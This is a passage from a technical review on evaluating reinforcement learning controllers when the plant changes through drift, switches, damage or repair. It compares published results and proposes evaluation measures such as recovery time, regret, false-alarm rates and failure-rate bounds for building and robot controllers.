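DDPG did better with the moderate increase and much worse with the large one, and both differences are several times the standard error. The size of the change may also matter in the grid experiment of Wibowo and colleagues, where PPO did better than DQN when the view shifted by one cell. A shift of three cells might have reversed the order, so the result applies to the one-cell shift, not to changes in observation generally.

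Notifying the controller of a change can also affect which method is best. In one test, the controller balanced a pole on a cart while the pole gained mass at every step, and it earned one point for each step before the pole fell. When notified, the planning methods received the current model.

| Method | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 149 | 703 |
| AlphaZero | 251 | 204 |
| DDQN | 96 | 101 |
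| PA-MCTS, mostly search | 109 | 1,392 |

AlphaZero did best of the four methods when they were not told of the change, but fell far behind both MCTS and PA-MCTS when all four were told. The test is extreme because the pole became ten times as heavy after only nine steps.

Notice of a change did not help in every task. When notified, DDQN retrained for 0.4 seconds on data from the new conditions. On the frozen lake with probability 0.8, this lowered its success rate from 91% to 53%. In a cliff-walking task, where each fall loses the agent 100 points, it raised the average score from −1,018 to −246 when the agent's moves were 60% reliable.

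The cliff-walking task also seems to test the effect of the temporal profile. In one version, reliability fell from 100% to 80% after the first move, and in the other it fell by two percentage points at each of the first ten moves. When the agents were not told of the changes, ADA-MCTS scored better than MCTS after the single drop (−524 against −774) but worse in the gradual version (−1,145 against −908).

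RATS's results cast doubt on timing alone as the cause of this apparent reversal. RATS scored −232 after the single drop and −708 in the gradual version, a difference equivalent to almost five falls. The two versions are identical from the tenth move onwards, and until then the gradual one is at least as safe. RATS doesn't learn during a run, so the first few moves should have had no lasting effect on its decisions. Different planner settings in the two versions may better explain the difference.

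### Damage, repair and safety

A method could do well in the tests so far without remembering earlier conditions. Memory matters when those conditions return, as they do after a repair. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether controllers can remember earlier conditions and stay within a safety limit.

The experiments used three simulated plants. HalfCheetah repeatedly lost and regained its front or back leg, with a change every million steps. Ant, a four-legged robot, lost and regained its two front or two back legs on the same schedule. Both robots earned more reward for running faster but incurred a cost whenever they exceeded a speed limit. In the third plant, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closed a tap, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated the sequence, spending two million steps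 on each task. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the cost was its tilt in degrees.

All the changes were abrupt, and the controllers were given the timing of each one. Losing a leg is a structural change, while changing the arm's task alters the reward and the objects the arm works with.

Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting by comparing the reward at the end of one visit to a regime with the reward on returning to it. They divided the drop by the total improvement on that task, so zero means no forgetting and a negative value means the controller did better on its return than at the end of the earlier visit. Each cell in the table gives reward (or success rate for the arm), forgetting and total cost, averaged over the tasks and five runs.

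| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.02 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.44 / 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.30 / 886 | 85% / 0.56 / 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 / 0.24 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.01 / 801 | 1% / −0.62 / 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.01 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.37 / 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.05 / 312 | 14% / 0.07 / 25,014 |

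CPO and CPPO-PID are designed to limit cost. EWC, short for elastic weight consolidation, is designed to limit forgetting. When a task ends, it estimates how important each network weight was to the controller's choices, then adds a penalty

Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

to the training objective for later tasks. Here θ*_i is the old value of weight i, F_i is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Safe EWC, which Coursey and colleagues developed, also subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

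Coursey and colleagues find a conflict between safety and retention. EWC preserves whatever the controller learned, including running too fast. A method that only limits safety cost does not protect earlier skills when the controller adapts to a new regime. On HalfCheetah, for example, CPO had 7% of PPO's safety cost but more than twice its forgetting.

The conflict isn't inevitable. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO and had 8% of PPO's cost. The safe methods' lower reward is a separate matter, because running within the speed limit earns less however little the controller forgets.

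The researchers also tried to preserve only safe behaviour, by giving less importance to weights associated with high cost. This variant reduced forgetting slightly on HalfCheetah, from 0.242 to 0.221, but its cost of 6,294 was almost as high as with ordinary EWC. Allowing the controller to forget unsafe behaviour did not stop it from learning it again.

Safety didn't carry over reliably from one task to the next. The rule about the mug stayed the same, yet CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button. It jumped again on the second switch, although the arm had already trained on the button task.

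Safe EWC's success on the two walking robots did not carry over to the arm, even though the changes there were also abrupt, announced and recurring. It had the lowest cost on both robots, with low forgetting. On the arm it succeeded in only 14% of attempts, so its low forgetting there means little, because it had hardly learned anything.

Success with announced changes may not carry over to unannounced ones either. EWC needs a signal that a task has ended, because it records the old weights at that point. Coursey and colleagues leave imperfect detection of changes to future work. They also suggest that simpler methods may be enough when change is gradual.

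### Actuators that weaken gradually

Gradual change can reward the opposite of what EWC does. Iten and colleagues, whose parking car did better when its controller periodically emptied its data store, also ran simulations with a pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged robot. In each, the maximum input declined over the episodes n according to

u_n = u_min + (u_max − u_min) e^(−an),

where a sets the speed of the decline. An exponential decline is fastest at the start. At a = 0.05, for example, half of the total loss occurs in the first 14 episodes and the next quarter takes another 14.

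Iten and colleagues compared a controller that kept all its data with one that periodically deleted all of it and one that kept only a recent window. In tests that started with a constant plant, all three performed about equally until the plant began to decline. The controller that kept everything then accumulated much more regret than the other two. Good performance on a constant plant therefore did not predict good performance under drift.

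Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, applied deliberate forgetting to both drift and sudden switches. Their method works on the controller's estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. It repeatedly picks states at random, whether or not the plant has visited them lately, and moves their estimates Q towards a baseline b:

Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηb

With η = 0.015, an estimate that receives no new data moves halfway to b after being picked 46 times. Old estimates fade without the controller having to detect a change.

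Störck and colleagues added this mechanism to two standard methods, DQN and SAC, and ran six tests of one or two million time steps without notifying the controllers of changes. In three tests, one physical parameter drifted in small random steps. For example, the pushing force in the cart-pole test fell from 10 to 0.9 in steps of 0.225, on average one every 11,000 time steps. In the other three tests, the rewarded target alternated between two options. The table gives average reward over ten runs.

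| Test | Change | DQN or SAC alone | With value decay | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | pushing force falls | 99 | 394 | 476 |
| Mountain car | engine force falls | −187 | −177 | −148 |
| Inverted pendulum | cart mass falls | 945 | 984 | 860 |
| Lunar lander, discrete controls | target pad switches | −281 | 14 | 24 |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | target pad switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
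| Box choice | rewarded box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on the base method in all six tests. It had the best average rank of the six methods compared, but its lead was not statistically significant. This deliberate forgetting came first even in the box-choice test, where the same two regimes kept returning and remembering them might have helped.

### Does the plant matter more than the change?

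The best argument that success can carry over comes from the tests by Störck and colleagues, where a method's average rank under drift was a good guide to its average rank under sudden switches. Value decay had an average rank of 2.0 in both the three drift tests and the three switching tests, and PPO had 2.3 in both. The other four methods, including periodic resets and a controller that stops learning early, kept nearly the same order.

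Rankings varied much more from one plant to another. PPO came first in the cart-pole test and fifth in the inverted-pendulum test, although both involve drift and a pole balanced on a cart. However, value decay and most of the other methods were built on DQN in the first test and on SAC in the second, so it is hard to say how much of the change in ranking is due to the plant.

NS-Gym provides a closer comparison because it tested a change with the same source, size, timing and notice on two maps. When moves became only 40% reliable without notice, RATS reached the goal in 60% of runs on the frozen lake, second only to ADA-MCTS. On a grid with two bridges, its average score was −0.98, where −1 means falling into a hole every time, and no other method did worse. The difference must come from the maps and their rewards. In the dormant-fault study, the best way of choosing test pulses also differed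 between robots with the same kind of fault.

The ranking of control methods can reverse on a single plant when only the change differs. This happens on the grid of Wibowo and colleagues when the source of the change varies, on the pendulum when its size varies, and on the cart-pole when the notice given varies. A controller that copes well with one change therefore won't necessarily cope equally well with others. These examples don't show how often rankings reverse, and two methods that swap places on a grid may not do so in a cooling plant.

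The evidence on temporal profile is weaker. The cliff-walking results suggest that timing can reverse a ranking, but they may reflect planner settings. Störck and colleagues' results conflict with this, but they are also inconclusive because the drift and switching tests used different plants. None of these experiments tested change driven by how the controller used the plant, so they can't show whether a method that handles weather would also handle wear that it causes.

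Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. The only physical system is Iten and colleagues' car, on which two controllers were tested under one kind of change. The cooling trials involved many kinds of change in real buildings, but only one learned controller, so they can't show whether a different one would have handled fouling better and a recalibrated sensor worse.

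## What must an evaluation distinguish?

Controllers can swap places when only the source, size or notice of a change differs, so a test result means little until the evaluator states which change the controller faced. Run and Ding propose a label with three parts for this purpose:

source / temporal pattern / observability

The notation was devised for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a controller's weights stay fixed after training and it adapts only through the record of past interaction it receives as input. An unannounced switch in the reward is labelled reward/abrupt/partial, where "partial" means that the evidence builds up over several steps. If the interface announces that the actions now have different effects, the label is action/abrupt/explicit. The same notation works for the room and other physical plants.

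| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| Deposits slowly reduce b from 1 to 0.5 | dynamics / gradual / partial |
| A technician cleans the heat exchanger and tells nobody | dynamics / abrupt / partial |
| The plant switches between heating and cooling each season, and the controller receives the current mode | dynamics / periodic / explicit |

If the controller had to work out the seasonal mode for itself, the last part of its label would be "latent".

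The label leaves out the size and direction of a change, which can matter a great deal. Fouling halves b and cleaning restores it to 1, so both move the same coefficient by the same amount. With no heat load, a controller that keeps its old rule after fouling loses 0.25 per step, but one that has adapted to the weaker actuator overshoots after cleaning and loses 4.3 per step. An evaluator who tested only fouling would miss the larger loss.

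The label also omits the driver, so it doesn't show whether the controller's own actions caused the change. Physical plants need an extra entry for dormant changes, which give no evidence until the controller acts differently. Run and Ding's closest category is delayed feedback, where the evidence arrives late.

### Two controllers with the same average

Suppose a test of building controllers lasts 1,000 five-minute steps, each scored from 0 to 1, and the plant changes once. Controller A scores 0 for the 100 steps immediately after the change and 1.0 on all the others. Controller B scores 0.9 throughout. Both average 0.9, but A leaves the building without useful control for more than eight hours.

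A's average also depends on how often the evaluator changes the plant. The average would be 0.5 with one change every 200 steps and 0.99 with one every 10,000 steps. B would still average 0.9, so the evaluator could make either controller look better by choosing the schedule. Reporting the loss per change avoids this, because operators can multiply that loss by the number of changes they expect.

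Averaging over separate runs can be just as misleading. A third controller might score 1.0 in nine buildings and 0 in the tenth. Its average is also 0.9, although it doesn't score 0.9 in any building. Run and Ding warn that an average over many hypothetical runs can differ from one deployed controller's performance over its lifetime, particularly if an early failure affects the data it later learns from.

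### Recovery time and dynamic regret

For a change at time τ, Run and Ding define the recovery time as

T_rec(τ, α) = min { k ≥ 0 : (1/w) Σ J(τ+k+i) ≥ α · (1/w) Σ J*(τ+k+i) },

where both sums run from i = 0 to w − 1. J is the controller's score, J* is the score of the best policy for the new regime, and α is the required share of that best score. The scores are averaged over w steps to smooth out noise.

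With α = 0.95 and w = 1, A recovers after 100 steps and B never does. With α = 0.9, B recovers immediately. The evaluator should therefore choose α before seeing the results, or report the recovery time for several values of α.

The formula needs adjusting when rewards are negative. The best average reward in the room is −1, and 90% of that is −0.9, which no controller can sustain. A sensible alternative is to cap the average cost at 1/α times the lowest attainable cost, which gives a cap of 1.11 here.

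Noise can make a controller appear to recover when it hasn't. After b has halved, a controller that never adapts has an average cost of 1.25, but more than 40% of its 20-step windows will fall below 1.11 by chance. The evaluator can avoid this error by repeating the test many times and averaging the costs across runs at each time since the change.

Runs that never recover need separate treatment. In the grid experiment of Wibowo and colleagues, an unrecovered run counts as 150 episodes and an unaffected one as zero. With rounded outputs, PPO's average recovery time over five runs was exactly 30 episodes. One unrecovered run and four unaffected ones would give this average, though none of them took 30 episodes to recover. Reporting the share of runs that recovered and their recovery times would be clearer.

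Run and Ding write dynamic regret in terms of each policy's long-run value, but for a score at every step the simplest form is

Regret = Σ [J*(t) − J(t)], summed over all steps t.

If the best possible score is 1 before and after the change, A has a regret of 1 per step for 100 steps and B has a regret of 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps, so both total 100. Total regret can't separate them either. The evaluator can separate them only by looking at regret by time since the change, because in the first 100 steps A accumulates 100 and B only 10.

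Regret is more useful when a change lowers the best possible score. If a broken heater limits every controller to 0.6, a controller that scores 0.6 has zero regret. Keplinger and colleagues note that the best policy after a change is usually unknown. Their toolkit instead measures how much the average return of a set of existing policies differs between the old and new environments. This shows how disruptive a change is, but not how close a particular controller is to the best possible score.

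### Alarms and safety during the transition

Recovery time includes both the time taken to detect a change and the time taken to recover after detection. If an alarm takes 74 steps and the controller then needs 26 steps to learn a new rule, faster learning can save at most 26 of the 100 steps. An evaluator should therefore report the detection delay separately. The report should also include the false alarm rate and the share of changes missed, because a useless detector that raises an alarm at every step would have no delay.

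A short recovery can still be dangerous. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives two conditions for safe adaptation: performance must return to normal quickly, and the controller must satisfy its safety constraints in the meantime. For example, a self-driving car that adapts too slowly to unfamiliar conditions could crash.

Reward and safety can rank controllers in opposite orders. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested three controllers that had to merge a simulated car onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The adaptive controller tightens its limits when it predicts that conditions will change faster than it can safely adapt. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

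| Controller | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.6 | 109.7 |

The violation counts cover the whole evaluation, so they don't show how many violations happened while a controller was adjusting. The adaptive controller also reads the current traffic conditions from the simulator, so the test doesn't show how many violations would result from slow detection.

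Suppose the room must stay within 3 units of its set temperature. With the correct rule, noise alone pushes the temperature outside this limit in 0.3% of steps. If b halves and the controller keeps its old rule, this rises to 0.7%. After the unannounced cleaning, it is 19% until the controller adapts. For each change, an evaluator should record how many violations occur before recovery, how long they last and how far the temperature goes beyond the limit.

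### Comparisons that separate explanations

A controller may do well after a change because it adapted, or because its old rule was still good enough. It may do badly because it didn't detect the change, or because it detected the change and responded poorly. The evaluator can separate these explanations by running a second version of the test that differs in one respect.

| Comparison | Question it helps answer |
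|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the controller | Did the controller adapt, or did its old rule tolerate the change? |
| A controller told the new regime | Was detection slow, or was control poor? |
| A run with no change | How often are there false alarms, and what does adaptation cost? |
| A return to an earlier regime | Does the controller remember what it learned? |
| A dormant change, then a task that needs the lost part | Does the controller find hidden faults in time? |

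When b halves with no heat load, adaptation can gain at most 0.25 per step over a frozen copy of the controller, so a good score mostly shows that the controller tolerates the change. With a known heat load of 2, adaptation can gain 3.6 per step, which makes this a much better test of adaptation.

Fixing a controller's weights may not be enough to freeze it. A controller with a memory of past interaction, like the one trained on many randomly varied buildings, can keep adapting with fixed weights. The evaluator also has to remove the controller's access to past data, as in the no-context baseline that Run and Ding recommend.

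Keplinger and colleagues distinguish between a monitor, which detects a change, and a model updater, which revises the controller's model. This suggests testing three versions of the same controller: one given no notice, one told only that something has changed, and one told the new values. The improvement from the first version to the second measures how much performance the controller loses by having to detect the change itself. The improvement from the second to the third measures how much it loses by having to work out the new values. Any remaining gap between the third version and the best possible score comes from control.

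In the cart-pole test, notifying the MCTS planner of the change raised its score more than fourfold, so its poor performance came mostly from an outdated model. DDQN gained almost nothing from the notice, so detection was not its main problem, although it might have benefited more with extra time to retrain.

The evaluator must know what a notice of change contains. In this toolkit, a planner told only that a parameter has changed still receives the original model of the environment, so it will keep planning with outdated values unless it can update them itself.

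**A run with no change** shows how often the monitor raises a false alarm and how much reward the controller loses by exploring or discarding data unnecessarily. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur at most once per 10,000 steps on average, the evaluator needs about 30,000 steps without one. That would take 104 days in the room, so a simulation is more practical.

In a simulation, the evaluator can also use the same random noise in the runs with and without the change. For a frozen controller in the room, measuring the effect of halving b then takes about a quarter as many steps. Run and Ding likewise recommend, for tests of old data, that the two versions be identical except for the feature under test.

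To test whether a controller remembers a regime, the evaluator can run the plant in that regime, switch to another and then return to the first. If the controller needed 25 steps to learn the heat load on the first visit and only four on the second, it probably remembered something, though it may have become better at learning heat loads in general. The evaluator can separate these explanations by also testing a copy of the controller without its data from the first visit when the regime returns. The order and timing of the regimes should also vary, since a controller with a clock could otherwise learn the test schedule.

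A test of memory should include both a case where old data are useful and one where they are harmful. Run and Ding point out that a controller can do very well under one-way drift by using only recent data, or when regimes return by keeping everything. Neither result shows that the controller can tell which data are still valid.

One way to test this is to add old data and measure the drop in performance. Suppose the heat load has jumped from 0 to 2 and the controller has taken 25 readings since then. Their average has an expected squared error of 0.04. If the controller also averages in 101 earlier readings, the error rises to about 2.6, and the average reward falls by roughly the same amount.

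**A dormant change.** If the room's heating loses half its power in May, a test that ends in August will give the controller a perfect score. The evaluator has to continue the test into cold weather, when the controller needs the missing power, and compare the result with that of a healthy plant. The test should include many healthy plants, because test pulses reduce a controller's performance whether or not there is a fault. The evaluator should also separately report the score on tasks that need the lost part, because in the dormant-fault study the average over all tasks hardly changed when a method missed every fault.

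### Should the evaluator announce the change?

Coursey and colleagues wanted to compare methods of learning, so they announced every change to keep their results from depending on how well a separate mechanism identified the task. This is a good reason, because if two controllers use different detectors and one recovers sooner, an evaluator can't tell whether it learned faster or started learning earlier. Some real changes are also announced, such as when a maintenance log records a heat pump replacement.

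Run and Ding point out that success with a clean task signal mostly shows that the controller can use the signal. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that the task is often unknown in real settings. The signal's timing also matters. With elastic weight consolidation, for example, a controller that receives the signal late has already begun to overwrite what it was supposed to save.

Announced changes are therefore suitable for comparing learning methods, but showing that a controller copes with change in operation also requires unannounced ones. An evaluator can test cases between the two by delaying the announcement. After the unannounced cleaning, the controller soon loses about 4.3 in reward per step, so announcing the cleaning a day late reduces total reward by about 1,200. When b halves with no heat load, the controller loses only 0.25 per step, or about 70 over the same delay. Testing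 several delays shows how fast a detector would have to be before a faster one made no difference to reward.

The evaluator can also announce changes that never happened. A controller that discards all its data after every announcement may do well when the announcements are perfect but badly when they come from a detector that raises false alarms.

### Counting changes instead of time steps

A long test can contain very few changes. The damaged-robot experiments of Coursey and colleagues last eight million steps, but each run has eight phases and therefore only seven changes. Each run thus provides a sample of only seven for estimating how often a controller fails after a change.

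Suppose a controller recovers from all seven. If its true failure rate were p and the changes were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n changes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 7, this is 35%.

| Independent changes with no failure | Failure rate not ruled out |
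|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the controller fails once, the evaluator needs 46 changes instead of 29 to show that the failure rate is below 10%.

Repeating the whole sequence helps, but perhaps less than expected. Coursey and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, giving 35 changes per method. If these were independent, 35 successes would rule out failure rates above about 8%. But the changes within one run all affect the same network, so one bad episode of learning could cause several failures. If outcomes within a run had a correlation of 0.5, the 35 changes would carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and 35 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

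Only two of the seven changes in each run introduce damage the robot hasn't experienced before. The other five return it to a condition it has already experienced. Success in all seven therefore provides much less evidence about how the robot handles new damage than about how it handles familiar conditions.

In a real building, three months of operation at five-minute intervals gives about 26,000 steps, but technicians may clean the heat exchanger only once in that time. Alternating days between controllers, as in the BCOOLER trials, makes the comparison fairer but doesn't add cleanings. The evaluator could imitate more changes in software, for example by halving every command to mimic a weaker actuator and later restoring the full commands to mimic a repair. With 100 steps between changes, 59 changes would take about three weeks. However, software can't reproduce everything that fouling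 does to a heat exchanger.

Repeating exactly the same change 59 times would give a precise result, but only for that change under those conditions. Varying its size, its timing and the weather makes the result apply more widely. The 5% limit on the failure rate then applies to the tested mixture as a whole, so a rare combination of size, timing and weather could still have a much higher failure rate.

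### Choosing among 64 cases

The classification so far has four sources of change (parametric drift, regime switching, structural change and human intervention) and four profiles (abrupt, gradual, periodic and adversarial). A change can also be announced, inferable, indistinguishable from another change, or dormant. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cases, some of which hardly ever occur. Some also overlap. For example, a repair is a human intervention, but it may alter only one coefficient.

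Testing all 64 cases thoroughly is impractical on a real plant. With 59 changes per case, the evaluator would need to make 3,776 changes, which would take 72 years at one a week. A simulation could run them much faster, but someone would have to model each case convincingly.

The evaluator could use a smaller design by arranging the sources and profiles in a four-by-four grid and assigning one degree of observability to each square, so that each degree appears once in every row and column. These 16 cases pair every source with every profile, and every degree of observability with each source and each profile. They don't test every combination of all three features, and they give common and rare changes equal weight.

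For a particular plant, it makes more sense to begin with the hazards. The evaluator can list plausible changes, estimate how often each happens and multiply that frequency by the loss the change would cause. The table does this for the room, using invented frequencies and a controller that corrects its estimate of b once a day and tracks the heat load with a window of 126 steps.

| Change | Label | Frequency | Loss each time | Average loss per year |
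|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer starts to read 2 units too high | observation / abrupt / latent | once in 10 years | 210,000 | 21,000 |
| Unannounced cleaning raises b from 0.5 to 1 | dynamics / abrupt / partial | once a year | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Heating loses half its power in summer | dynamics / abrupt / dormant | once in 20 years | 18,000 | 900 |
| Heat load jumps by 2 at the change of season | dynamics / periodic / partial | twice a year | 170 | 340 |
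| Fouling lowers b from 1 to 0.5 over a year | dynamics / gradual / partial | once a year | under 5 | under 5 |

The thermometer fault comes first because it lasts so long. The controller loses 4 per step, and if a technician checks the thermometer once a year, the fault will last six months on average. Slow fouling comes last because daily corrections easily keep up with it. The order would be different for a controller that never updates b. It would lose far more from fouling, but the cleaning would restore the conditions for which its rule was correct.

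No controller can identify the thermometer fault from a single thermometer, so this test measures how much harm the fault does and whether a second sensor would be worth buying. The dormant heating fault likewise tests the maintenance plan as much as the controller.

Average yearly loss shouldn't be the only criterion, because one disaster can produce the same average as many small discomforts. The evaluator should test any change that could freeze the pipes or injure someone, however rare it is. Hostile changes should also be judged separately, since nobody can reliably estimate how often an attacker will try. There is more reason to include hostile changes in the evaluation if the building's sensors are accessible over the internet than if the sensors are connected only to the controller.

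Run and Ding suggest a minimum set of tests that can fill gaps in a hazard list. For each source of change that a controller is meant to handle, the tests should include at least one temporal pattern in which old data are harmful and at least one case in which the controller can't read the new regime from a label. In the room, the unannounced cleaning meets both requirements for a change in the dynamics. The seasonal jump in heat load also tests whether the controller can reuse what it learned in earlier years.

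Wibowo and colleagues recommend limiting any claim of robustness to the conditions tested. For the room, an evaluator could report that the controller recovered within two hours after all 59 unannounced simulated cleanings, with heat loads between 0 and 2. The report should list the important cases left out, such as sensor faults, attacks and wear caused by the controller, and give the reason for each omission. Where a serious hazard remains untested, operators need to know what other protection they have, such as the yearly thermometer check.
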